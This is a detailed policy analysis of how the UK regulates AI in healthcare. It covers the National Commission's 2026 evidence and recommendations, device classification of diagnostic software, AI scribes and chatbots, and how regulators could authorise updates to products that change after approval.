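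The second source was the Health Foundation's annual online survey, which reached about 8,000 members of the public and 2,027 NHS staff between July and October 2025. Among the public, 55% thought that technology in general improved the quality of care. Another 13% thought it made care worse, up from 8% in each of the two previous years. People were warier of AI. Clinical Services Journal's *Public back new NHS App functions, but many remain cautious about AI* reported that 38% expected it to improve care and 19% expected it to make care worse. Just under half would use a proposed "Doctor in Your Pocket" feature for non-urgent problems. Women, people aged 16 to 24 and people on lower incomes tended to be less supportive of AI in healthcare.

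These surveys are a better guide to public opinion than the call for evidence, but the Commission can learn little from them about the rules. Few people know whether a symptom checker belongs in Class I or Class IIa, and respondents did not need to know this to answer the surveys.

### The workshops in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York

The Health Foundation commissioned Ipsos to run a deliberative study of how people would weigh speed against safety once they knew more. In such a study, members of the public hear from experts and discuss realistic cases before reaching a view. In March and April 2026, 78 people from Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York took part in a series of three workshops, some online and some in person.

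Participants' highest priority was accuracy. They generally expected an AI tool to perform at least as well as the relevant clinician would with enough time, according to Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities*. This is a demanding standard, because clinicians often lack that time. Participants valued speed as a way to reduce waiting lists, but only after they felt sure of accuracy and oversight. They accepted lighter requirements for administrative tools than for diagnostic ones. They wanted regulators to monitor products continuously and to be able to step in when something went wrong.

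Thornton, Gardner and colleagues published the results on the same day as the Commission's report, in *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (2026). The commissioners had seen an advance copy. The study produced five principles for regulation, and the MHRA's press release names four of them:

- Accuracy is the public's top priority.
- Human oversight is a critical condition for using AI.
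- Regulation should be proportionate to the risks.
- AI should not result in worse care for any group.

A study of 78 people can show how people reason and what changes their minds, but not what share of the country would agree. None of the three locations is in Scotland or Northern Ireland, which have separate health services. The method does have an advantage over a poll, because participants had to face trade-offs that a survey question can leave out. In their foreword to the MHRA's summary of the call for evidence, Denniston and Hughes wrote that views became more nuanced when people could explore real examples.

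National Voices, a coalition of patients' charities, ran smaller online groups for 26 people from groups often overlooked in research: 11 young people, nine unpaid carers and six people with a learning disability. Those with a learning disability wanted much stronger proof of safety before AI had any part in high-stakes decisions. The carers feared a two-tier service in which people who could not use digital systems would get worse care.

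### What the figure of 12,000 people includes

When the Commission reported in September, the MHRA said the Commission had gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people, the largest engagement of its kind in the UK on regulating healthcare technology. The press release gives no breakdown, but the size of each activity shows roughly how much it contributed to the total.

| Activity | People or responses |
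|---|---|
| Health Foundation annual survey, public | about 8,000 |
| Ipsos poll | 2,214 |
| Health Foundation annual survey, NHS staff | 2,027 |
| Call for evidence | 761 |
| Public webinar, live audience | 363 |
| Discussions with professionals | 117 |
| Deliberative workshops | 78 |
| National Voices groups | 26 |

These add up to more than 13,500, so the MHRA must have left something out or counted differently. Whichever activities it counted, survey respondents almost certainly make up more than four-fifths of the 12,000. Most of those respondents answered an annual survey that the Health Foundation had started before the Commission existed. The number of people who discussed regulation in any depth was in the hundreds.

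The public webinar was an hour-long question session on 20 May 2026, which Hughes had advertised in MHRA's *Shaping the future of healthcare* (2026). The public sent in 180 questions, many of them about safety, accountability and what happens after a product goes into use. The webinar gave the Commission a sense of people's concerns but was not designed to measure them.

### How much the evidence can support

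To find out how often the existing rules let unsafe products through, researchers would have to examine a sample of the AI devices on the market, including those in Class I, and count how many were unsafe, or search hospital records for AI errors that nobody reported. The Commission's published research programme included neither. Even a perfectly representative survey could not show how often unsafe products get through, and neither could the MHRA's incident reports, because they miss so many problems.

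The Health Foundation searched existing research for evidence of harm from healthcare AI. Among 267 records, it found 16 relevant studies on how to classify these harms, and it also interviewed four experts. The Foundation identified many possible harms, from wrong diagnoses to loss of trust, but found little real-world evidence about them. A separate review of public attitudes covered 32 British studies, most of which asked people about hypothetical uses of AI.

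In the call for evidence, 73% of the people and organisations who chose to answer the question on safety standards thought the standards were insufficient. This figure does not show how many AI products are unsafe or how widely the public shares that view. The MHRA describes no weighting, so a royal college with thousands of members appears to count the same as one patient. The agency also cautioned that its summary drew no conclusions about how the current system performs.

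The consultation is more useful for identifying where the rules cause difficulty, because people who use them can describe problems that a regulator might miss. Respondents' complaints about updates, monitoring and unclear boundaries match problems the AI Airlock observed while working with 11 real products. But that sample was too small, and too deliberately chosen, to show how common the problems are.

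## The September 2026 verdict and its 44 recommendations

The Commission's central conclusion was that regulation and "assurance" of healthcare AI need to be "more proportionate, lifecycle-based and system-wide", according to the MHRA's *What the National Commission’s recommendations mean for you* (2026). Assurance includes checks outside device law, such as a hospital's own safety assessment.

The Commission qualified most of its criticisms. It wrote that the current rules were "largely" designed for products that change less than AI does, that some Class I products "may" warrant more oversight, and that the framework does not "easily" let manufacturers keep their models up to date. It did not conclude that the AI products now in use are unsafe, and its evidence could not have supported that conclusion.

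### The argument

According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the Commission described the products that the rules were written for as "more static and easier to reliably assess at a single point in time". An assessor who approves a hip implant, for example, can expect next year's implants to be the same. AI products may change quickly, perform differently in different places, and depend on the data, working practices, people and organisations around them.

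Each of these differences makes a check before sale less informative. If the manufacturer revises the product, the assessor has examined a version that hospitals no longer use. If performance varies between hospitals, good results in one are weaker evidence about the next. If safety depends on the users, an accurate product can still contribute to harm when staff misread its output or stop checking it. The last two problems arise even if the manufacturer never changes the software. In the AI Airlock pilot, trainees in Glasgow agreed with their X-ray tool more over time, which testing the software alone could not have predicted.

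The Commission wrote that as products become more adaptive, identifying and checking their changes before sale will become "more difficult and impractical". Models also need regular upkeep to remain safe, and HTN quotes the Commission as saying that the current framework does not make this easy. A rule meant to protect patients from untested changes could therefore leave them with an outdated model.

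The Commission's three adjectives follow from this argument. Oversight should be "lifecycle-based" because a product's performance can change after approval, and "system-wide" because a manufacturer does not control how a hospital uses its product. It should be "proportionate" partly because regulators cannot watch every product equally closely. Neil Lawrence, who chaired the Commission's Technology group, said in the MHRA's press release that generative AI systems can behave differently in different circumstances and evolve after deployment, so regulators cannot rely on a single approval.

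The contrast with the existing rules is less sharp than this suggests. Manufacturers must already reassess a device when they change it, monitor it in use and report serious incidents. Many conventional devices also depend on their users' skill. The Commission allows for this with the word "largely", and it recommends that the MHRA "continue" to tailor its surveillance requirements.

The Commission's complaint about Class I is separate from its complaint that one approval is not enough for products that change. It found that manufacturers themselves classify many AI products as Class I, which leaves regulators with a limited understanding of the risks and benefits to patients. No outside body assesses most of these products, so even a single independent check before sale would be a considerable improvement for some of them.

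### Reform or replacement

The Commission recommended reforming the existing regulatory framework, although its report's title refers to "a future regulatory framework". Robinson (2026), in *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare*, quotes the most relevant recommendation, which is that the MHRA should "systematically review and update, as necessary, the existing UK Medical Devices Regulations" so that they suit software and AI better. AI products with a medical purpose would still be regulated as medical devices and assigned risk classes. The words "as necessary" leave the MHRA to judge how much of the text has to change.

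Companies would also still need approval. Under staged authorisation, a company would have to show that its product deserves full authorisation, and would produce some of the evidence during supervised use. The MHRA's press release could give the impression that approval would no longer be needed, because it presents continuous monitoring "rather than" approval at a single point. Most of the professionals, healthcare providers and companies in the consultation had also preferred reform to a complete overhaul.

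The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare made its bigger departure by looking beyond devices to accountability, clinical practice and the way healthcare organisations are run. Its recommendation on telling patients about AI refers to "AI-enabled products", a wider term than "AI-enabled medical devices", so it can cover tools that the device rules leave out. Several of its recommendations on devices also apply to medical software whether or not it uses AI.

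### Four assumptions that AI upsets

Ten weeks before the Commission reported, the MHRA's chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, gave a broader explanation of why AI is difficult to regulate. He was answering questions from a House of Lords inquiry on 30 June 2026. According to the transcript, House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Innovation in the NHS* (2026), he said that regulation at his agency, and probably at others, had rested on four assumptions:

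- **Development is slow.** Medicines take many years to reach the market, while AI develops much faster.
- **Entering the market is expensive.** A new medicine costs hundreds of millions or even billions to develop, but medical software does not.
- **The product stays the same.** A conventional drug does the same thing after it is licensed as before, and AI does not.
- **The disease is fairly common.** Developers now increasingly aim medicines and software at smaller groups of patients.

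Tallon was comparing AI mainly with medicines, which the MHRA licenses itself. Device law has always covered cheap, simple products such as bandages, so the assumptions about time and cost fit the agency's experience with drugs better than they fit the 2002 Regulations. Only the assumption that products stay the same is central to the Commission's argument.

The other three still point to practical difficulties. When development is quick and cheap, regulators can expect more products, many of them from small companies with little experience of regulation. Small groups of patients make evidence harder to collect, as the Airlock found with Eye2Gene, the tool for genetic eye disease.

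Tallon also told the peers that he did not want to prejudge the Commission entirely, but expected it to shift the emphasis from approval before sale to surveillance afterwards, with repeated checks. He also expected regulators to look at a product's context: whether the professional understands it, whether the hospital can control changes in its performance, and whether the developer maintains it and reports problems. Both ideas appear in the report of the Commission, which Tallon's agency had set up.

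His other prediction was that regulators would give more weight to the harm caused by holding technology back. When a peer asked about doctors using ChatGPT, he gave one reason: if approved products arrive too slowly, clinicians will end up using tools that nobody has regulated for medical use. This risk is plausible but hard to measure, and a regulator could use it to justify approving almost anything on thin evidence. Staged authorisation is one way to limit that danger, because patients get earlier access to a product while the regulator restricts its use.

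### The three chapters

The first chapter, "Proportionate lifecycle regulation", is mainly about the product, covering which software counts as a device, how strictly regulators should check it, how manufacturers may update it and how new products reach patients. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare asked regulators to consider benefits as well as risks. It also treated health equity, meaning whether a product serves different groups of patients fairly, as part of safety and performance. An AI tool with good average accuracy may still be unsafe for some groups. In their foreword, the Commission's chairs asked readers to judge every recommendation by its effect on everyone, not only the majority.

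The second chapter, "System-wide responsibility and safe management", covers the organisations and people around the product. The Commission proposed a "shared-responsibility model" in which manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators have distinct duties. Cambridge University's AI programme, ai@cam, explained the reasoning in *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). It argued that asking whether a model is safe is necessary, but that a hospital must also ask whether its own staff are using the model safely for their particular purpose.

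ai@cam also warned against relying too much on a "human in the loop", a person who reviews or approves what the AI does. That person may be responsible on paper for a decision that the system has in practice already settled. This complicates the strong public demand for human oversight, because a hospital could meet it formally without giving the clinician enough time or information to disagree. Sharing responsibility has a risk of its own, which is that each organisation assumes another is dealing with a problem. The Commission's answer was to have contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers set out who does what.

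The third chapter, "Trust, transparency and predictability", covers what different groups need to know. Patients want to know when AI is used in their care, and clinicians need to know when to question its output. "Predictability" refers to companies' need to know what regulators will expect of them. The Commission recommended that companies be able to talk to regulators early in development.

The Commission also recommended that the MHRA give manufacturers guidance on human factors, the study of how people interact with equipment and with each other at work. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) welcomed this recommendation in *Our response to the National Commission recommendations*. HSSIB had recently begun investigating ambient voice technology in hospitals.

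### What each group of recommendations would require

The table groups the recommendations by the gap they address, based on accounts by HTN, Robinson, the MHRA and HSSIB. The last column gives an assessment, not made by the Commission, of what each group of recommendations would need given existing law. The table lists "Ministers" where the MHRA could not act without a change in the law.

| Gap | Main recommendations | Who would act | What it needs |
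|---|---|---|---|
| Developers cannot easily tell which software is a device | Update the definition; consider regulating products by function | MHRA, ministers | Legislation, guidance |
| Many AI products are in Class I on their maker's word | Base classes on clinical risk and the device's lifecycle | MHRA, ministers | Legislation |
| The rules make updates difficult | Authorise planned changes in advance | MHRA, ministers | Legislation, guidance |
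| Some evidence emerges only in real use | Staged authorisation; more use of sandboxes | MHRA, ministers, healthcare providers | Legislation, money |
| Products may serve some groups badly | Treat health equity as part of safety and performance | MHRA, manufacturers | Guidance |
| Problems in use go unnoticed | Regular performance reports; version tracking; a better Yellow Card scheme | MHRA, ministers, manufacturers | Legislation, guidance, money |
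| The MHRA's enforcement powers are too weak | Fines and other financial penalties | MHRA, ministers | Legislation |
| Healthcare providers may not be ready for AI | A toolbox for assessing readiness; a shared store of good practice | DHSC, devolved health departments, providers | Guidance, money, cooperation |
| Frontline staff may carry too much responsibility | Contracts that set out each side's duties | Manufacturers, healthcare providers | Cooperation |
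| Patients may lack redress after poor care | Talks between health organisations across the UK | DHSC, health organisations | Cooperation, possibly legislation |
| Patients may not know that AI is involved | A consistent, proportionate approach to telling them | Health organisations across the UK | Guidance, cooperation |
| Safety information is hard to find | A public search for devices and incidents | MHRA | Money |
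| Designs may not suit the people using them | Guidance on human factors | MHRA | Guidance |
| Developers cannot predict what regulators will want | Earlier contact with regulators; educational resources | MHRA, other regulators | Guidance, money |

(DHSC is the Department of Health and Social Care, of which the MHRA is an agency.)

### Where the work falls

The Commission made its widest range of proposals about monitoring products in use. It recommended surveillance that matches a product's risks, regular performance reports, a process for manufacturers to report declining performance, better information sharing, improvements to the Yellow Card scheme, and a way to identify which version of a product a hospital is using. These proposals fit the central argument, because regulators have to find out after sale what earlier checks cannot establish, and they fit the broad agreement about surveillance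 in the consultation.

The MHRA has the most to do, with a part in ten of the table's 14 rows. Four of the five recommendations that Robinson quotes are addressed to it. Tallon told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that the agency had recovered from budget cuts and grown from about 1,075 staff at its lowest point to about 1,600. But those staff also regulate medicines. He said that when he arrived in April 2025, the agency was much less mature in regulating devices, and AI in particular, than medicines. It has since recruited four senior people from the United States to lead its AI work.

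Hospitals appear in fewer rows, but much of the daily work would fall to them. They would supervise products under staged authorisation, notice when performance changes and make sure staff understand what they are using. A toolbox can help a hospital work out what it lacks but does not provide the staff. Jennifer Dixon, one of the commissioners, said in the MHRA's press release that the real test would be whether the NHS had the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale now needed.

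The changes in six of the 14 rows clearly need legislation, including those with the most force, such as new risk classes and fines. Ministers should be able to make many of them with their existing powers under the Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021. Most of the remaining changes depend on guidance, money or cooperation and could in principle happen faster, though the MHRA's record since 2022 suggests that guidance can also take years.

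New British approval rules might also reach fewer products than the Commission's recommendations imply. Tallon told the peers that most AI devices used in the UK have the EU's CE mark, and he described draft legislation that would give devices approved in the United States a fast route into Britain. A stricter British assessment would not affect products that arrive by either route unless ministers attached conditions to it. Tallon wanted the MHRA to have the power to assess devices itself, as it does medicines, instead of leaving this to approved bodies. That would give it more control over products that take the domestic route, but companies could still choose another one.

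The recommendations also differ in how much action they call for. The Commission said that the MHRA "should introduce" a way to identify AI devices in use, and it will be fairly easy to tell whether the agency has done so. But it said only that the MHRA "should consider" regulating products by function, which the agency could satisfy by considering the idea and rejecting it. MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) records that ministers accepted all 44 recommendations, but accepting a recommendation to consider a change does not settle whether the rules will change.

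## Which AI products count as medical devices and how strictly they are checked

The Commission's first recommendation concerns how AI products qualify as medical devices and which risk class they belong in, according to the MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). The MHRA has no jurisdiction over a product that is not a device, and usually nobody outside the company examines a Class I device before sale. The manufacturer makes the first decision on both qualification and risk class, and the Commission found problems with both.

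Whether software counts as a medical device depends on what its manufacturer intends it to do, so two programs that do similar things can be classified differently. According to *AI as a medical device*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, software that analyses a user's information over time and advises on preventing particular conditions may be a device, while software that uses a person's input to select general information about those conditions, as a search engine would, may not be. However, selecting information becomes more like giving advice as the selection is tailored more closely to the user.

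Hospitals use other software that is just as hard to classify. BCS's *MHRA call for evidence*, a submission from the professional body for computing, lists systems that coordinate clinical work, models that sort a whole population by risk of illness, and decision support built on general-purpose AI. All of these can influence clinical decisions but may not count as medical devices.

Part of the uncertainty comes from the 2002 Regulations, whose list of medical purposes leaves out prediction and prognosis. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices includes both. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) quotes the British list, but includes prediction and prognosis when it explains why particular products are or are not devices. The developer of a model that predicts who will get diabetes therefore has to work out whether prediction counts as prevention or monitoring.

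### How software that influences care can be in Class I

Britain takes its classification rules for general medical devices from an annex to the EU's 1993 directive. The MHRA's guidance on ambient voice technology identifies two of these rules as the most relevant. Rule 10 puts a device in Class IIa if it allows "direct diagnosis" or monitors vital physiological processes, and in Class IIb if it monitors changes that could put the patient in immediate danger. The rest of Rule 10 deals mainly with physical equipment, such as scanners and radiation devices. Software counts as an active device, and Rule 12 puts all active devices not covered by other rules in Class I.

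For most diagnostic software, then, the class depends on the meaning of "direct diagnosis". The MHRA considers that a product allows it in any of three cases:

- The product provides the diagnosis by itself.
- It provides decisive information for making a diagnosis.
- Its manufacturer claims that it can perform a clinician's diagnostic tasks or support a clinician in performing them.

For a product that the public uses, even an indicative diagnosis may be enough. The guidance also describes software that estimates the probability of a disease from a consultation, which clinicians are meant to rely on when choosing a treatment. The MHRA would put that software in Class IIa.

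This is a fairly broad interpretation, and a company that followed it would put most diagnostic AI in Class IIa. Software can still fall into Class I in two ways. The manufacturer may decide that its product's output is helpful but not "decisive", and nobody checks that judgement before the product goes on sale. Or the software may inform treatment instead of diagnosis. For example, a program that suggests a new dose after a doctor has diagnosed high blood pressure is a device because its purpose is treatment. But it diagnoses nothing, so Rule 12 would probably put it in Class I, even though a wrong dose could seriously harm the patient.

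Rule 11 of the EU's 2017 regulation applies specifically to software. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in at least Class IIa. It moves up to Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to Class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. The maker of the dosing program would therefore need a notified body's certificate to sell it in Northern Ireland or the EU, but could declare it compliant itself to sell it in Great Britain. The difference matters most for products sold only in Great Britain, since a company that wants to enter the EU market needs the outside assessment anyway.

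The Commission criticised the number of AI products that manufacturers declare to be Class I. Some of these manufacturers may have misjudged the class, which is a problem for enforcement. Others, like the maker of the dosing program, may have applied the rules correctly and still arrived at a class too low for the risk, which only new rules can fix. In its evidence to the Commission, ABHI, the trade association for health technology companies, called enforcement among self-declared products "especially low-visibility". It argued that without credible enforcement, regulation no longer creates fair competition. A company that pays for an outside assessment can lose business to a competitor that wrongly declares a similar product to be Class I.

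### An ambient voice tool, feature by feature

Whether an ambient voice product counts as a medical device can depend heavily on a regulator's interpretation. Bristows' *New MHRA guidance on regulation of Ambient Voice Technology (AI Scribes)* traces confusion about these products' status to ambiguous MHRA guidance on digital mental health products in February 2025. NHS England then issued its own guidance, which in effect treated every ambient voice product as a medical device.

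In October 2025 NHS England invited suppliers to join a national registry. They had to hold what the AI and Digital Regulations Service called "class 1 Medical Device Accreditation" and a current assessment under DTAC, the NHS checklist for digital products. But no outside body accredits ordinary Class I products, so suppliers met the first requirement by making their own declaration. They also certified their own entries in the registry.

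The MHRA published its guidance on 29 July 2026. HTN's *MHRA clarifies regulatory medical devices status of ambient voice technologies* (2026) reports that the MHRA's chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, said NHS organisations, suppliers and clinicians had been asking which products counted as medical devices. NHS England removed its own account of the law from its guidance.

The table follows a hypothetical tool in a GP surgery as its maker adds features. In versions 1 to 6, the doctor checks everything the tool produces. The second column applies the MHRA's examples. The last two columns are an assessment based on the British and EU classification rules, because the MHRA did not assign a class to each example.

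| Version | Device in Great Britain? | Likely British class | Likely EU class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Transcribes or summarises the consultation | No | None | Unsettled |
| 2. Also fills in lists of problems and medicines, and points out possible gaps | No | None | Unsettled |
| 3. Also suggests clinical codes for conditions named aloud | No | None | Unsettled |
| 4. Also drafts letters, using the patient's record | No | None | Unsettled |
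| 5. Also suggests treatments for the condition the doctor has diagnosed | Yes | I | IIa or higher |
| 6. Also suggests diagnoses | Yes | IIa | IIa or higher |
| 7. Also decides which tests are needed and orders them without asking the doctor | Yes | IIa or higher | IIa or higher |

The tool becomes a device at version 5, the first version to add clinical information of its own. Earlier versions only rearrange what people said or what the record already contained. The EU entries for those four versions are unsettled because, as Bristows notes, the EU has not issued definitive guidance on these products.

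Small design changes can make the tool count as a medical device at an earlier version. Version 3 may suggest the code for asthma if the doctor says "asthma". But if it inferred from talk of wheezing and inhalers that the patient probably had asthma, it would be deducing a diagnosis, which the MHRA's example excludes. Version 7 is at least Class IIa because it still suggests diagnoses. A tool that ordered tests without making any diagnosis would be harder to classify in Britain, because neither Rule 10 nor Rule 12 refers to whether a clinician approves what the software does.

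The company could also turn version 1 into a medical device by changing only what it claims about the product. The MHRA gives the example of a tool that only summarises conversations but counts as a medical device because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". Disclaimers do not exempt a product. If the company advertised a feature that suggests diagnoses, the law would still apply even if an on-screen warning said that the product does not replace traditional diagnosis.

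Large language models complicate this approach because their output can go beyond a product's intended purpose without anyone asking for it, as some of Tortus's notes did in the AI Airlock. In its July guidance, the MHRA says that unintended output does not by itself give a product a new purpose, but that manufacturers should design their products to stay within their intended purpose.

It is not clear how the MHRA could enforce this against a company whose product is not a device. Bristows suggests that the MHRA might treat a failure to limit the software as an implied medical claim, which would make the product a device. It also suggests that the company might be in breach of DCB0129, the NHS clinical safety standard for manufacturers, and lose the right to supply the NHS. This second route would not protect patients of a private clinic that bought the same tool.

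### Doctors' objections and the safety investigation

The trade association techUK supported the guidance in *Ambient voice technology regulation*, arguing that most of these tools do administrative work and that treating them as devices had only been a cautious, interim position. According to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, doctors and patient advocates were dismayed and objected that the decision leaves doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have not been trained to assess.

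The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) challenged the distinction, arguing that similar tools could face different rules because they are marketed differently. It also said that when a summary informs a diagnosis or treatment decision, the software provides decision support "in all but name". For example, a summary that omits a patient's remark about chest pain could mislead the next doctor as badly as a poor recommendation would.

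The MHRA's examples assume that a clinician will review the summary and correct such errors, but clinicians may check less carefully as they come to trust the tool. Even so, the RCP's criticism applies more to the law than to the MHRA's reading of it, because under the 2002 Regulations the manufacturer's stated purpose determines whether a product is a medical device.

Clinicians may also struggle to find out whether a tool is a medical device. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a preprint on the AI scribes available to UK clinicians, reports that they lack support in checking a product's regulatory status or its maker's claims about data.

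*The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* gives the reasons for investigating these tools by HSSIB, the body that investigates patient safety problems in England. Hospitals are adopting them faster than anyone has established their safety, and national literature has focused on efficiency. HSSIB also found signs that the ways of recognising and reporting AI incidents were not yet mature enough to give confidence that people were spotting new risks.

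The investigation focuses on acute hospital care for adults. HSSIB wants to know how the tools have contributed, or could contribute, to patient harm, what risks they pose, and how local and national organisations understand their accountability for safety. These questions apply whether or not a tool is a medical device, so the investigation can cover products outside the MHRA's jurisdiction. HSSIB expects to publish its findings in summer 2027.

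### Chatbots and health advice

The same definition applies to chatbots. In *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023), the MHRA said that a general-purpose model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it. A model probably is a device if someone develops, adapts or directs it towards a medical purpose, or if its developer claims that it can serve one.

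Many people who ask a chatbot about their symptoms are therefore using a product outside the device rules. Digital Health's *One in four UK patients using AI and social media* reports how common these sources of health information have become. It quotes Ed Middleton, the MHRA's director of strategy, as saying that chatbots can be helpful for general information but should not replace a health professional's advice. His advice to patients places no duty on developers.

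A chatbot designed for health is harder to keep outside the medical device rules. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in the United States in January 2026. Users can upload their health records and get help understanding test results. OpenAI confirmed that month that it would not offer the product in the UK or the EU until it had worked through additional compliance measures (Pye, 2026, *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK*). In its marketing, OpenAI describes the product as neither a diagnostic nor a symptom-screening tool (Petrie-Flom Center, *AI in Medicine*). *Ali Vaziri comments for Vogue Business on AI health chatbots* (Lewis Silkin, 2026) argues that such disclaimers are unlikely to settle whether a product counts as a medical device, because regulators will look at what it does in practice.

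If the MHRA treated a health chatbot as a device, the chatbot could easily reach Class IIa, because an indicative diagnosis may be enough to put a product for the public in that class. Yet someone in Britain could paste their test results into a general chatbot, which does not count as a device, and perhaps get much the same answer.

### What the Commission recommended

The Commission recommended updating the definition of a medical device to make clearer when the law covers software and AI. Adding prediction and prognosis to the definition, as the EU has done, would settle some cases. It would not meet the RCP's objection, because the manufacturer's stated purpose would still decide whether a summarising tool is a device. But if the law gave less weight to that purpose, and actual use were enough to make a product a device, a general chatbot would become one as soon as people asked it about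 a rash, and a search engine might too.

Regulators could avoid both problems by looking at what each part of a product does. Robinson quotes the Commission's recommendation that the MHRA "should consider a function-based approach", given how complex these products are becoming. For the GP's ambient voice tool, this could mean regulating the feature that suggests diagnoses but not the transcription. It might also make claims and disclaimers less important, depending on how the MHRA defined a function.

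According to HTN, the Commission wanted classification to take account of clinical risk and the device's lifecycle, and to address the "known limitations" of self-declared Class I. Clinical risk would be a better guide than "direct diagnosis" for the dosing program, which could seriously harm patients without diagnosing anything. Taking account of the lifecycle could mean reviewing a product's class as it gains features. BCS had asked for explicit triggers for reclassification, and the change from version 5 to version 6 of the ambient voice tool would be an obvious one.

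Companies would spend more time and money if their products moved to a stricter class. A manufacturer whose product moved from Class I to Class IIa, for example, would have to pay for an approved body's assessment. Small firms, which made up most of the first applicants to the AI Airlock, would find this hardest. Approved bodies also assess many other kinds of device, so a sudden influx of software could delay their assessments too. The EU had a similar problem when it introduced its stricter regulation, and in 2023 it extended the deadlines for older devices, partly because notified bodies could not certify them all in time.

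Stricter classes could also leave some patients less protected, because a company could avoid an expensive assessment by removing a feature or toning down its advertising until its product no longer counted as a device. Patients might then be less protected than they would be with a Class I product, whose maker must at least hold clinical evidence and report serious incidents. Ministers would therefore need to consider the definition of a device and the classes together.

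To address the problem of cost, the Commission proposed a proportionate approach to low-risk devices. It said only that some Class I products may warrant oversight beyond self-registration before healthcare providers use them. This oversight need not be a full assessment by an approved body. The MHRA could check a sample of declarations, or publish each product's intended purpose, as members of the Airlock's expert committee had suggested. It could then reserve the full assessment for products such as the dosing program. This would limit the burden on approved bodies, but the MHRA would need staff for the checks.

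The MHRA's draft regulations of May 2026 would do little of this because, according to Latham & Watkins, they would generally leave standalone medical software in Class I. Unless ministers change the draft, the Commission's classification system will need further legislation. The MHRA plans to consult on qualification and classification in 2027, when HSSIB also expects to publish its findings on ambient voice tools.

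## Approving products that change after approval

If ministers moved more software out of Class I, independent assessors would examine more products before sale. But an assessor examines only the version the manufacturer submits. The manufacturer may replace that version within months, and a hospital may change the product's input data.

In its evidence to the Commission, ABHI distinguished "locked" algorithms, which do not change by themselves, from "adaptive" ones, which update themselves in use. It argued that locked algorithms carry risks comparable to those of ordinary software, so existing surveillance may be enough for them. This distinction is a reasonable way to decide where regulators should look hardest, but it understates the risk that a locked model can become less accurate, without any change to its code, when the data it receives differ from the data it was trained on.

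The United States has the same difficulty. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, judges a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. It generally requires another submission when a device needs to change. *FDA Oversight* (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025) also describes the agency's frameworks as built for static devices. The FDA now has a partial remedy, and the MHRA plans to introduce a version of it.

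### A hospital changes its X-ray machines

Suppose the Leeds company has sold its Class IIa chest X-ray tool to 30 hospitals, and one of them replaces its X-ray machines. The new machines process images differently, so healthy lungs and tumours don't look quite like those in the training data. The tool used to flag 90 of every 100 lung cancers at this hospital, and now it flags 82. Radiologists still read every image, but eight more of every 100 patients with lung cancer wait in the ordinary queue.

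To retrain the model, the company needs X-rays from the new machines, along with later scans or biopsies that show which patients had cancer. Collecting these can take months under any device approval rules, because the hospital must agree to share the data and some diagnoses only become clear with time.

The company then retrains the model and tests it. The test has to include images from older machines, because the other 29 hospitals still use them. Retraining can improve a model's results on one kind of image and worsen them on another.

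Next, the company has to decide whether the change is "significant". MHRA's *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report* (2026) explains that the current rules depend on that word, in its account of a February workshop that treated retraining as a typical update. The word is hard to apply to a retrained model, which has the same purpose, appearance and instructions as before but could give a different answer on any image.

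If the company decides the change is significant, its approved body has to review it before release. The company updates its technical documents, submits its test results and pays for the review. If it decides the change is minor, it can record its reasons and release the new version straight away, but the approved body or the MHRA may later disagree. Either way, each hospital then has to repeat any of its own checks that the update affects.

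Leaving the old model in place costs the company much less. To update it, the company would have to pay for a review to fix a problem at one hospital out of 30, and it might have to pay again when the next hospital buys new machines. It may prefer to save up several changes and submit them together, which could leave the first hospital using the outdated model for a year or more. By law, the company must monitor its product and correct serious safety problems, so it could not knowingly leave a dangerous model in use. The incentive to wait matters most when accuracy has fallen enough to affect patients but not enough to make the product clearly unsafe.

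A manufacturer selling in the EU has a similar problem. It must put a significantly changed release through a new conformity assessment before selling it, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists. A hospital that builds its own machine learning device must also decide whether each change is significant and, if so, reassess the device before using it on patients.

This example fits the Commission's finding that the current framework does not easily allow timely updates. HTN reported a similar view from the earlier consultation, that the rules are "not well suited to iterative and adaptive AI systems". The consultation could not establish how many hospitals have outdated models for this reason, or how much of the delay comes from approval rather than data collection.

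Some healthcare software is already updated frequently. Accurx's vice-president told Healthcare Management, for *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*, that the company checks a random sample of its ambient voice tool's notes every month and feeds every problem back into the product. If a tool like this is not a medical device, its maker can update it without consulting a device regulator. Makers of Class IIa products often have to consult one first, even though their products may need updates just as much.

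### Authorising changes in advance

The Commission proposes that manufacturers plan changes and have them authorised before they are needed. According to HTN, it wants the MHRA to provide clear mechanisms for this. The main one under discussion is a predetermined change control plan, which the NHS's *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* describes as a way for manufacturers to make pre-defined software changes without seeking approval for each one.

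The FDA developed the idea, and Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022. Under the FDA's final guidance (2024), a manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device, and the agency reviews them together. The table lists the plan's three parts and applies them to the X-ray tool, using invented figures.

| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer sets out | Example |
|---|---|---|
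| Description of modifications | The specific changes it intends to make | Retrain the model for new X-ray machines |
| Modification protocol | How it will collect data, retrain, test and release the update | Train on at least 2,000 images from the new machines; release only if the tool flags at least 88% of cancers on separate images from both old and new machines |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol controls the risks | Better results on new machines; possible worse results on old ones, or for some patients |

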